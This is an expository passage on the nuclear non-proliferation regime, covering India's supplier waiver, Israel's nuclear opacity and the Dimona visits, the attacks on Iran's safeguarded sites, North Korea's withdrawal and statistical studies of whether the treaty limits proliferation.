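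Exempting a single named state lets governments judge that country's record without entitling other outsiders to the same treatment. But those governments must then explain why the state deserves an exemption, and in 2008 American strategic interest was an obvious part of the reason. A named exception also sets no conditions that the remaining outsiders could meet to qualify. Pakistan tightened its export controls after the Khan affair without coming any closer to a waiver.

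General criteria would offer that incentive and look fairer, but governments would have to decide how strict to make them. If the criteria require only what India has already done, Pakistan can meet most of them too. If they also require a clean export record, they exclude Pakistan for something it can no longer change. Requiring candidates to ratify the test ban or stop making bomb material would benefit other states far more, but India refused those terms in 2008. Any general standard would also create a permanent third class of states that have nuclear weapons and access to nuclear trade but never signed the treaty. Some of the treaty's strongest supporters therefore dislike even good criteria almost as much as bad ones.

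Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group until the Seoul meeting and has led the IAEA since 2019, proposed a compromise in December 2016. His draft listed nine commitments for applicants outside the treaty. They would have to separate civilian plants from military ones, declare the civilian plants to the IAEA, accept safeguards on them and have an Additional Protocol in force. They would also promise not to use imports in unsafeguarded plants, not to test nuclear weapons and to support the wider non-proliferation regime. They would describe their intentions on the test ban treaty, and an outsider admitted before another would promise not to block the other's admission.

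The last commitment was meant to help Pakistan, because the consensus rule would otherwise have let India, once admitted, keep Pakistan out for good. Pakistan still objected that the other eight fitted India's existing arrangements too closely. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association complained that India could claim to meet nearly all of them without doing anything new. Both criticisms have some merit. A rule can be worded generally and still describe particular countries, as the NPT's cutoff date does. Israel could hardly satisfy the draft without saying which of its plants are military. The group did not adopt the draft.

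Some of the opposition has since softened. In December 2022 The Strategist's *Why New Zealand should back India's bid* (2022) revived the argument for admitting India to the group. In March 2025 New Zealand's prime minister, Christopher Luxon, appeared to endorse India's bid during a visit to Delhi, where he was seeking a free trade agreement. The New Zealand Labour Party's *Luxon quick to give away principled position on nukes* (2025) accused him of abandoning an objection that New Zealand had long shared with Ireland, Austria and China. Labour was attacking a political opponent, but the objection it described was real. China's objection now matters most, and China has shown no sign of dropping its demand for equal treatment of Pakistan.

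In 2026 India still trades under the waiver and remains outside the group that granted it. India has kept its moratorium on nuclear testing since 1998, so no supplier has had to decide how an Indian test would affect that trade. Suppliers are now more likely to face that decision. Srivastava wrote in 2008 that India had kept its freedom to test in case China, Pakistan or the United States tested first, and reports in 2026 suggested that the United States might resume explosive testing. If it did and India followed, American law would still require the United States to stop its own nuclear exports to India unless the president intervened.

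## Israel: an undeclared arsenal outside the treaty

Israel is the only nuclear-armed state that has never admitted having the weapons. Independent researchers put the arsenal at about 90 warheads, but Israeli governments neither confirm nor deny that it exists, a policy scholars call opacity or nuclear ambiguity. Israel kept this policy even after evidence of the program became public. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the nuclear complex near Dimona, gave photographs of the site to a British newspaper, and Israel jailed him for 18 years.

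Israel defends its decision to stay outside the treaty by pointing to dangers in its region. It has fought several of its neighbours, some of which still do not recognise it, and Iraq, Libya and Syria all broke their safeguards obligations while they were members of the treaty. Israel therefore wants peace and mutual recognition before it discusses disarmament. Its diplomats seldom raise India's objection to the two classes of states, and Israel voted for the treaty's text in the General Assembly in June 1968. Equal rules would not meet Israel's objection, because it would still have to give up its weapons before it had peace and recognition.

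### The visits to Dimona

In 1957 France secretly agreed to help Israel build a nuclear complex in the Negev desert. Cohen and Burr (2025) explain in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* that very few people in either country knew the plans included a six-storey underground plant for separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Avner Cohen is the leading historian of Israel's nuclear programme, and William Burr collects declassified nuclear documents at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

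The United States discovered the Dimona complex in late 1960. One intelligence report that December listed a separation plant, but from 1961 until at least 1967, American analysts estimated that Israel had not yet decided whether to build one. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science.

In the spring of 1963 President Kennedy demanded that American scientists visit Dimona twice a year. His officials feared that Israel could otherwise unload the reactor's fuel every six months, which would yield the most material for weapons-grade plutonium. Letters published by the National Security Archive (2019) show Ben-Gurion trying to change the subject. Egypt, Syria and Iraq had just proclaimed a military union to liberate Palestine, and he wrote of "another Holocaust" and asked for outside security guarantees. Kennedy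 refused because such an open favour to Israel would have damaged American relations with the Arab states. India sought nuclear guarantees four years later and also failed to get them.

Ben-Gurion resigned in June, before the American ambassador could deliver Kennedy's harshest letter. His successor, Levi Eshkol, received nearly the same text in July. It warned that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Eshkol took more than six weeks to agree to regular visits and never committed to two a year.

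American scientists visited Dimona in 1961 and 1962, and then once a year from 1964 to 1969. Israeli staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. They concealed the underground plant and disguised other equipment so that the site looked like a training centre for a future power industry. In late April 1967 the American team reported categorically that Dimona had no reprocessing plant, either finished or under construction. Israel had finished the reprocessing plant by 1965 and begun producing weapons-grade plutonium in 1966. It assembled two or three devices just before the war of June 1967.

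The US Atomic Energy Commission, which supplied the experts, had warned in 1963 that such visits could not rule out military use, because the visitors would not see the internal records needed to account for nuclear material. Some of the scientists who went in 1969 complained that their government would not support a real inspection, in which they could ask directly relevant questions. Inspectors from an allied country had political reasons to be polite, which probably helped persuade American officials that they needed a general treaty with international inspectors.

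### The understanding of 1969

The Non-Proliferation Treaty made Israel's ambiguity harder to sustain, because signing would mean renouncing nuclear weapons and refusing would suggest that Israel wanted them. In autumn 1968 American officials tried to get Israel to sign in return for F-4 Phantom jets. The National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT* describes the talks between Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, and Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence.

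Since 1965 Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. When Warnke asked what that meant, Rabin answered that an untested device was not yet a usable weapon, so introducing one would involve testing it. Warnke replied that the United States had not tested the Hiroshima bomb before using it. He thought physical possession was enough to count as introduction. He also wanted a joint memorandum with some means of checking the promise, but Israeli representatives appealed to the White House, which made him drop it. The two men exchanged letters in which each government kept its own definition, and Israel got the aircraft without signing the treaty.

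Richard Nixon's new administration reopened the question in 1969. In *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program is*, Burr and Cohen (2014) find that the State Department and the Pentagon both wanted Israel to sign the treaty and stop its weapons programme, but the State Department preferred to begin with persuasion, while the Pentagon wanted firm demands from the start. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, warned in July that without pressure the United States would join "a conspiracy with Israel" that left dangerous matters in Israeli hands.

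Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, considered the more modest aim of persuading Israel to keep any nuclear weapons secret. In *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969), he reasoned that Washington could not control the programme and that Israel might already have weapons. But Washington might persuade Israel to keep them secret, which would be enough because the international effects would begin only when the programme became public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*, he feared that public knowledge could lead the Soviet Union to supply stockpiles for Arab states.

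Kissinger also listed the objections. The United States would become complicit in Israel's possession of nuclear weapons, which would be hard to defend while professing to oppose their spread. Israel could also indirectly reveal its weapons without breaking its word. Nobody has established whether Nixon read this memorandum, but the policy he adopted was close to it.

Nixon would not use the Phantoms as leverage. On 26 September 1969 he met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone. Historians have found no record of the conversation but have reconstructed its result from later papers. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) concludes that Meir apparently promised not to test nuclear weapons, declare them or make them visible, and that the White House then stopped pressing Israel. Geronik (2018) describes the same exchange, in which the United States promised not to press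 Israel to join the treaty.

At a meeting in October, Rabin answered the administration's questions about what Israel had promised. According to the minutes, reproduced in *NSSM 040*, a file of declassified papers, he defined the introduction of nuclear weapons as the change from a "non-nuclear weapon country" into a nuclear one. Kissinger told Nixon that they could now claim an Israeli assurance to remain a non-nuclear state as the treaty defines it. That assurance committed Israel to very little, because the treaty's cutoff date made it a non-nuclear-weapon state however many bombs it built, and Israel had not accepted the treaty's ban on building them.

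On 23 February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of the conversation between Nixon and Meir, Israel did not intend to sign the treaty. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona. Nixon had told his officials in February 1969 not to press any government to join the treaty. But in Israel's case he also accepted silence about a programme that his intelligence agencies thought had produced a bomb or soon would.

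### What each side gained

Keeping its arsenal undeclared let Israel have a deterrent without quarrelling with its main arms supplier. It also gave Israel's neighbours less reason to build bombs of their own. By the spring of 1969, every Arab country except Algeria and Saudi Arabia had signed the treaty, according to an American memorandum that Israel National News quotes. Those governments would have found it harder to defend their signatures at home if Israel had announced its arsenal, but they could treat a rumoured one as unproven.

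The United States avoided having to choose between an ally and its non-proliferation policy. In 1975, when a congressman asked about Israel's weapons, the State Department would not say for certain that Israel had them, although American intelligence had no doubt. Soon afterwards, Congress passed the laws that penalised Pakistan and later India. An Israeli test or declaration would have made it much harder for presidents to avoid applying those laws to Israel.

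Israel's opacity arguably did less harm to the treaty than an open arsenal would have. Israel claimed no status from its weapons and did not encourage other governments to see the bomb as a mark of rank. But its Arab neighbours had promised to stay without nuclear weapons and accept inspection, while Israel would not discuss the weapons it had. The Security Council could tell India and Pakistan to stop their programmes after their 1998 tests, but Israel gave it no similar occasion to act.

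### The Middle East resolution and the zone

Iran and Egypt proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East in 1974, and Egypt widened the proposal in 1990 to cover chemical and biological weapons. Israel accepts such a zone in principle as the last stage of a regional peace process, while Arab governments want it sooner, as a step towards peace.

The Arab states could press their view at the 1995 conference because the United States wanted them to accept a permanent treaty. They were reluctant to make their promises permanent while Israel stayed outside the treaty. Their first draft resolution criticised Israel by name, and the United States objected. The United States, Russia and Britain then sponsored a milder text, which the conference adopted alongside the extension. This text called on all states in the region to join the treaty, accept full-scope safeguards, and take practical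 steps towards a verifiable zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles to deliver them.

The resolution named no country and set no deadline. More seriously, the treaty's members had promised something that depended on a non-member. The United Arab Emirates, Djibouti and Oman joined the treaty by early 1997, leaving Israel the only state in the region outside it. The 2000 review conference called on Israel by name to join, but Israel did not.

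In 2010 Egypt got the review conference to agree that the UN Secretary-General and the resolution's three sponsors would convene a conference on the zone in 2012, with all the states of the region attending. Israel called the decision hypocritical because the document named Israel but did not criticise Iran. A Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, spent a year consulting governments, but in November 2012 the United States announced that the conference could not take place. Israeli and Arab diplomats met several times in Switzerland in 2013 and 2014 but failed to agree on an agenda. Israel wanted to include conventional arms and other threats to its security, while Egypt wanted to concentrate on the zone.

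At the 2015 review conference, the Arab states tried to end Israel's ability to delay the regional conference. The final draft instructed the Secretary-General to convene it by 1 March 2016, whether or not states in the region had agreed on an agenda. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft, and Flatoff and Kimball attribute the failure of the whole review conference to the American refusal. Israel attended as an observer without a vote, but an ally with a vote defended its position. The other parties also lost the document's provisions on disarmament and inspections, which were unrelated to Israel.

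The American objection had some merit, since a conference without Israel could not create a zone. But Israel could block a conference indefinitely by refusing to agree to an agenda, and it kept its arsenal in the meantime. The Arab states had made a permanent concession in 1995, and when the other side did not keep its promise, they could withdraw that concession only by leaving the treaty.

They moved the question to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2018 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to convene a conference on the zone every year until the region concludes a treaty. The first met in New York in November 2019, and others have followed almost every year. Arab states and Iran take part, and Britain, China, France and Russia have sent observers, but Israel and the United States have stayed away. The participants can work out definitions, inspection rules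 and the text of a treaty, which would save time if Israel changed its mind. But like the members of the prohibition treaty, they are mostly negotiating obligations they already have.

### The attacks on Iran's inspected sites

Iran, unlike Israel, is a treaty member under full-scope safeguards. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three sites, which Radio Farda's *آژانس* lists as Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the board's vote. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors were due there on 13 June but the attacks prevented the visit.

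The IAEA estimates that Iran then held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Weapons need roughly 90 per cent, and this stock would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. After the twelve-day war, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. It later let inspectors into most of the undamaged plants but not the bombed ones. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) cites a letter of 2 February 2026 in which Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression.

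American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February and expected technical talks to continue the following week. Two days later the United States and Israel began a second war, and nuclear facilities again came under attack. iEnergeia.gr's *ΔΟΑΕ* reports that the targets included Bushehr, a power station Russia built and helps run. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

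In November, the IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation", according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency also said that without Iran's cooperation, it could not conclude that all declared material remained in peaceful use. This failure of verification does not prove that Iran has diverted any material.

These events led to the legal dispute at the 2026 review conference. Iran and some other governments objected that two nuclear-armed states had violated international law by attacking the safeguarded facilities of a non-nuclear-weapon state. One of the two, Israel, has never joined the treaty or allowed IAEA inspectors into Dimona. The United States and many Western governments replied that the IAEA board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

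Iran's foreign ministry disputes that finding. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman as saying that the alleged non-compliance stems from the attacks. The attacks cannot explain the June 2025 finding, which came before them and concerned older traces of uranium. They are a more plausible explanation for the later loss of access, although the IAEA maintains that Iran's duties continue.

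The Western reply shows that Iran was not a member in good standing, but it does not make the attacks lawful. Neither the treaty nor the IAEA's statute lets individual governments enforce safeguards by bombing. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains that under the statute, a finding of non-compliance leads to a report to the Security Council, which can then decide on binding measures. The IAEA's board put off that report three times and had not made it when either war began.

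The attackers therefore have to rely on self-defence, which Israel and the United States invoked before the Security Council in June 2025. Many lawyers accept force against an imminent attack but not against a danger that might develop later. Israel National News reported in November 2025 that the IAEA had no credible evidence of a coordinated weapons programme, which makes it hard to establish that a nuclear attack was imminent. Defenders of the strikes can answer that Iran was a short technical step from weapons-grade uranium, and that waiting for proof of a bomb might have left it too late to stop one.

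The Security Council faced a similar case in 1981, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq was a treaty member, and its reactor was under safeguards. The Council unanimously condemned the attack, called it a serious threat to the safeguards system and asked Israel to accept inspection of its own nuclear facilities. The United States voted for that resolution, but in 2025 it was one of the attackers and could veto any similar text.

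President Trump has cited the danger of an Iranian bomb to justify both wars. Iran denies wanting a bomb, and its mission to the IAEA has accused the United States of seeking Iran's surrender and its oil. Israel has an obvious interest in remaining the only nuclear-armed state in the region, but a government that sincerely feared an Iranian bomb would have acted in much the same way. The attacks therefore do little to show which motive mattered more.

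### Recognition for India, silence for Israel

India and Israel both kept their weapons outside the treaty, but they wanted different things from its members. India wanted uranium, reactors and acceptance as a nuclear power. Governments could give it the first two, and something close to the third, through the 2008 waiver. Israel, which has no nuclear power stations, mainly wanted other governments not to press it about its weapons. It did show some interest in nuclear trade, and in a 2007 paper to the Nuclear Suppliers Group it proposed general criteria for dealing with states outside the treaty, which the group did not adopt.

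A waiver on India's model would have been awkward for Israel even if the group had offered one. A separation plan like India's would have required Israel to list Dimona either as civilian, which would have opened it to inspectors, or as military, which would have meant admitting what it was for. More than forty governments would also have had to debate in public why Israel deserved an exception, and Arab states would have brought up the 1995 resolution. Israel wanted silence about its weapons, and the United States could provide most of that without a vote by the suppliers, by not asking about the weapons and by opposing other governments' attempts to set a date for discussing them.

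## Late joiners, North Korea's withdrawal and the evidence on what keeps states in

Between 1991 and 1998 Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Ukraine joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states, while France and China joined as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty's unequal clauses had not changed, so changes in these governments' circumstances must explain why they joined.

### The states that joined in the 1990s

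By 1989 South Africa had secretly built six simple uranium bombs and was working on a seventh. F. W. de Klerk, who became president that September, ordered their destruction, and South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July 1991. He told the public about the bombs only in March 1993. IAEA inspectors then examined the programme's records and found no sign that any weapon remained.

South Africa's security had improved before it disarmed. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, where they had been fighting the South African army, and the Soviet Union was pulling back from the region. De Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation, and giving up bombs that no longer had a purpose was an easy way to help do that. Some observers suspect that the white government did not want a black-majority government to inherit the bombs. The timing also fits that explanation, since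 South Africa disarmed before its first democratic election in 1994.

Argentina and Brazil had rejected the treaty as discriminatory, and under military rule both worked on enriching uranium, partly because each feared the other. Their rivalry eased before either country returned to elected government. Dunlap, in a University of Chicago study of the two programmes, finds that diplomats and senior politicians began a serious effort at nuclear cooperation nearly a decade before elections returned, although the sensitive work continued. The elected presidents who took office in 1983 and 1985 went further and visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency through which each inspects the other's plants, and agreed to accept full-scope IAEA safeguards.

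Argentina joined the treaty in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998. Joining added few obligations, because both had already accepted nearly everything the treaty required under an arrangement that treated them as equals. Nuclear suppliers had also tightened their export conditions. Germany, Brazil's main nuclear partner, announced in 1990 that it would demand full-scope safeguards for new exports, and the other suppliers followed in 1992. But the joint arrangement already met that demand, so pressure from suppliers better explains why the two countries let inspectors in than why they later joined the treaty. Brazil joined without dropping its objection, and its congress approved membership on the understanding that effective steps towards nuclear disarmament would follow.

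Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Russia controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a great deal of money to turn the weapons into an arsenal of its own. Other governments accepted only Russia as the Soviet Union's successor as a nuclear-weapon state, so Ukraine could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. In January 1994 it agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its power stations and American help with dismantling missiles. On 5 December 1994 it joined the treaty in Budapest, where the United States, Russia and Britain signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

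The Budapest memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine, and Russia broke it in 2014 and again in 2022. The Loop's *Nuclear future* argues that the invasion and Russia's nuclear threats might push more countries towards nuclear weapons, because staying in the treaty depends on trusting the nuclear-weapon states. Ukraine itself has stayed in the treaty. It could not launch the missiles it had in 1994, and they probably would not have become a deterrent in time. Russia's breach is more likely to damage future bargains, because a government with weapons to give up will now ask for much more than a signed assurance.

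France and China could join without giving up any weapons. France had said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a member. China had long denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly, but after the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 it wanted to repair its foreign relations. Both governments announced in 1991 that they would join, in time to vote on the treaty's extension. But membership required them to put safeguards on their nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, and China adapted slowly. In the mid-1990s, for example, a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for centrifuges.

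The four countries that joined late as non-nuclear-weapon states did so after the bomb had lost most of its value to them, either because a rivalry had eased or because the weapons were unusable. None of them won a change to the rule it had criticised.

### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it power reactors in return, and put off inspections until 1992. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) compares North Korea's declaration with what the inspectors found. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. Plutonium slowly produces americium as it ages, so the proportion of americium in a sample gives the date of separation. Samples from the plant pointed to three operations between 1989 and 1991, and IAEA officials estimated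 a total of 7 to 14 kilograms, which might be enough for one or two bombs.

The IAEA asked to see two waste sites, and North Korea refused. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect, after the United States agreed to continue direct talks. Peh and Park think North Korea created the crisis to get those talks. They led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994, in which North Korea froze its plutonium plants and stayed in the treaty, and the United States promised energy aid, relief from sanctions and an assurance against nuclear attack.

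A member that threatened to leave had thus received an offer that no compliant member could expect. The agreement kept the plutonium plants idle for eight years, but it largely confined inspectors to the frozen sites, and they missed a secret programme to enrich uranium. The agreement collapsed after the United States confronted North Korea about this programme in October 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and on 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal with immediate effect, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993.

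Article X requires a departing state to explain its withdrawal but does not authorise anyone to judge the explanation. The three-month notice period gives other governments time to respond, but in 2003 they did very little. The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council in February. The Council discussed it on 9 April, the day before the withdrawal is usually considered to have taken effect, and took no action because China opposed any. It imposed its first sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb. At the treaty members' meeting in spring 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether the country was still a party to the treaty.

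This weakness had causes that a better withdrawal clause would not have removed. President Clinton had considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants in 1994 but decided against it because of the losses a war would probably bring. In early 2003 the United States was about to invade Iraq, and North Korea could still shell Seoul.

Peh and Park argue that the treaty and the IAEA should be judged by whether they detect violations, since neither can punish them. By that test they succeeded in 1993. But a government thinking of cheating cares less about detection than about its consequences. North Korea gained concessions in 1994 and met no immediate penalty in 2003. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. Proposals to make a departing state return the technology it acquired as a member have made no progress, partly because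 many non-aligned governments resist any new limit on their right to withdraw.

### Iran's debate about leaving

The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026 led Iranian lawmakers to draft bills to leave the NPT, which Iran had long threatened to do. UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that members of parliament have registered ten. On 20 September, one bill reached the board that manages parliament's business, according to state-run Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026) reports that nine days later the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said parliament would consider withdrawal.

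By late November parliament had still not voted on any of the bills. Ebrahim Azizi, the chairman of its national security committee, said on 23 November that leaving was "a state-level decision" and that parliament would legislate urgently once the state had decided (TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). His remark suggests that the bills are mainly a signal. Parliament can move quickly when the leadership wants it to, as it did during the war of June 2025, when 221 of the 223 members present voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA.

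Supporters of withdrawal say that membership has brought Iran nothing and has helped its enemies. Al-Manar, a Lebanese channel linked to Hezbollah, quotes one member of parliament who complained that inspectors' visits had done great damage. Another said that people who once chanted for their right to nuclear energy now claimed a right to leave the treaty, and a third said that people now wanted a warhead. In Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), a senior member of parliament questioned whether the treaty still mattered after the attacks. These politicians favour withdrawal, so their reports of public feeling are weak evidence.

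The foreign ministry has been more careful. Its spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said in October that Iran would meet its obligations while it remained a member, although political and expert circles were seriously considering withdrawal. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* adds that Iran was considering a Russian offer to take custody of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A government that had decided to build a bomb would be unlikely to consider handing over the material for it, unless it was stalling.

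Iran has strong reasons to keep threatening to leave the treaty without doing so. Withdrawal requires three months' notice, which would give the United States and Israel a reason to attack again and time to prepare. Iran's safeguards agreement would end with its membership, and Russia could then no longer supply fuel for the Bushehr power station without breaking the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. Iran would also lose Article IV, on which it bases its claim to a right to enrich uranium.

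But membership did not protect Iran from attack, which weakens the main benefit a non-nuclear-weapon state expects. Iran could also give better reasons for withdrawing under Article X than North Korea did, since the bombing of inspected nuclear plants is plainly an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject. Withdrawal would still not cancel the IAEA's finding that Iran had already broken its safeguards agreement.

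### Why counting members proves little

Few states that joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states have tried to build a bomb while members, and only North Korea has gone on to acquire one. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American research institute CSIS, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The treaty may not be the reason, because states choose whether to join, and those that never wanted weapons join most readily. Researchers call this a selection effect.

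An invented example shows how misleading the effect can be. Suppose that 100 states have no interest in the bomb and all of them join the treaty, while another 20 are interested and only 10 of those join. Suppose also that the treaty does nothing, and that among the interested states, half of those that joined and half of those that stayed out start a weapons programme.

| | Members | Outsiders |
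|---|---|---|
| States with no interest in the bomb | 100 | 0 |
| States with an interest | 10 | 10 |
| States that start a programme | 5 | 5 |
| Share that start a programme | 4.5 per cent | 50 per cent |

Outsiders seem eleven times as likely as members to start a programme, although the treaty has not influenced anyone.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of member. Some governments never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one but joined reluctantly, under pressure or to gain technology. In other countries, a later government with nuclear ambitions regretted the promise it had inherited. South Korea was a reluctant member, ratifying in 1975 while secretly working on a weapon. Iran ratified under the Shah in 1970, nine years before the revolution that brought the present system to power. The treaty can restrain only the reluctant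 and the regretful, and no data set identifies them reliably, because these governments want to look as if they never wanted a bomb.

Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, in "Leaders and Laggards" (2004), analysed how long states took to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty and found that security and economic concerns both affected the timing. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, used a similar method to study the regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons from places such as Latin America and Africa. Among the 109 states eligible to join one, those involved in military conflicts or with nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify. States that expected a future conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify, possibly because nuclear powers are asked under these treaties to promise not to use nuclear weapons against members.

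"Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the best-known attempt to separate the treaty's effect from selection. Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed 13 earlier quantitative studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. For their own analysis, they treated each country in each year as one observation. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified, given its circumstances, and compared observations that were similar except that one country was a member and the other was not.

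After this matching, the estimated chance that a state would be pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it, a large effect. These rates describe the matched cases, though, and a typical small state outside the treaty would not have had a 6.65 per cent chance.

Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure. If leaders who secretly wanted a bomb also avoided the treaty, the estimate overstates the effect of membership, because members were less likely to want a bomb in the first place. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be very strong to reverse their result. CSIS accepts this as the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that anyone can settle the question without an experiment, which is impossible to run.

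The comparison may also understate the treaty's effect, because it measures only the difference between members and outsiders. An outsider may hold back too, because its neighbours have joined or because exporters will not sell to it. Jeffrey Kaplow, in the chapter *Compliance* of his book *Signing Away the Bomb*, finds that states are more likely to comply after years with few violations and more likely to cheat when violations are widespread. He supports this with statistical tests on members' weapons programmes and with Japan's repeated reconsideration of the nuclear option. If he is right, an Iranian withdrawal could do more harm than the loss of one member suggests, because other states would come to expect more violations.

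### Whether technical assistance undermines restraint

The treaty rewards members with civilian nuclear technology, some of which helps in making a bomb. Fuhrmann's "Spreading Temptation" (2009) compared civil nuclear cooperation agreements with the record of weapons programmes from 1945 to 2000. States that received civilian help were more likely to begin a weapons programme, especially if they faced a military threat. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's "Talking Peace, Making Weapons" (2014) found a similar link for the IAEA's own technical assistance with the nuclear fuel cycle (producing and reprocessing fuel).

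Selection also complicates these findings. A government that privately wants the option of a bomb has good reason to ask for help with enrichment, so the help may result from its interest in weapons rather than cause it. Brown and Kaplow found the link only for fuel-cycle projects, which fits both explanations because a future weapons programme would need these projects most.

Hymans, an American political scientist, argues that civil cooperation often hampers weapons work in developing countries. His main case is Yugoslavia under Tito, where foreign contacts gave nuclear scientists opportunities to leave or to pursue careers of their own. Nicholas Miller offers a different explanation in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He argues that civilian programmes do increase technical ability, but that governments worried about proliferation offset this with inspections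 and threats of sanctions. He suggests that their warnings were partly self-defeating, because they led to measures that prevented proliferation.

Together, these studies provide stronger statistical support for restricting enrichment and reprocessing than for restricting reactors or medical uses. But the restrictions on enrichment and reprocessing are also the ones the non-aligned states resent most. Exporters could still treat buyers more equally by applying the same criteria to all of them.

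### Whether slow disarmament drives proliferation

Many non-nuclear governments warn that other states will not stay non-nuclear forever if the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) examines this claim by distinguishing the ways disarmament might affect other states and identifying the evidence that would test each one. He concludes that visible commitment to disarmament tends to increase support for non-proliferation, but that disarmament alone would not solve the regime's problems because many other factors influence governments.

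The evidence linking disarmament to states' support for non-proliferation is much better than the evidence linking it to their decisions about their own weapons. It is hard to name a government that started a weapons programme because the United States and Russia disarmed too slowly. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all had particular enemies in mind. Disarmament has stalled since 2010, and no new weapons programme is publicly known to have started since then. Most known programmes did begin before 1990, when arsenals were at their largest, but the end of the Cold War reduced both the arsenals and many of the conflicts behind the programmes.

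Sceptics doubt even the weaker claim. *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"*, published on former American official Christopher Ford's website, New Paradigms Forum, argues that President Obama's disarmament policy improved the atmosphere at meetings without changing any government's position or behaviour. In 2012 the Non-Aligned Movement unanimously backed Iran's interpretation of the treaty.

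The Security Council's vote on sanctions against Iran in June 2010 is a small test of Ford's and Knopf's arguments. It came two months after the signing of New START and days after a successful review conference. Brazil and Turkey voted against the sanctions, which supports Ford, since the policy was meant to win the goodwill of non-nuclear-weapon states like them. Russia and China voted in favour. Better relations between Washington and Moscow, including New START, probably helped win Russia's vote, but other bargaining mattered too. The case is consistent with Knopf's cautious conclusion but adds little support for it.

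Disarmament could also push some states toward nuclear weapons, since allies that rely on the American arsenal may want their own if they think the United States is giving up the means to protect them. Large American cuts after the Cold War did not have this effect, perhaps because the allies faced less danger in those years. Allies now seem to worry more about whether the United States would fight for them than about the size of its arsenal.

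### Protection, pressure and difficulty

Scheinman lists several explanations for the small number of nuclear powers, including a shared norm, rules to uphold it, cooperation among the major powers and American security guarantees. These explanations are hard to weigh against one another because most states had more than one reason not to acquire nuclear weapons.

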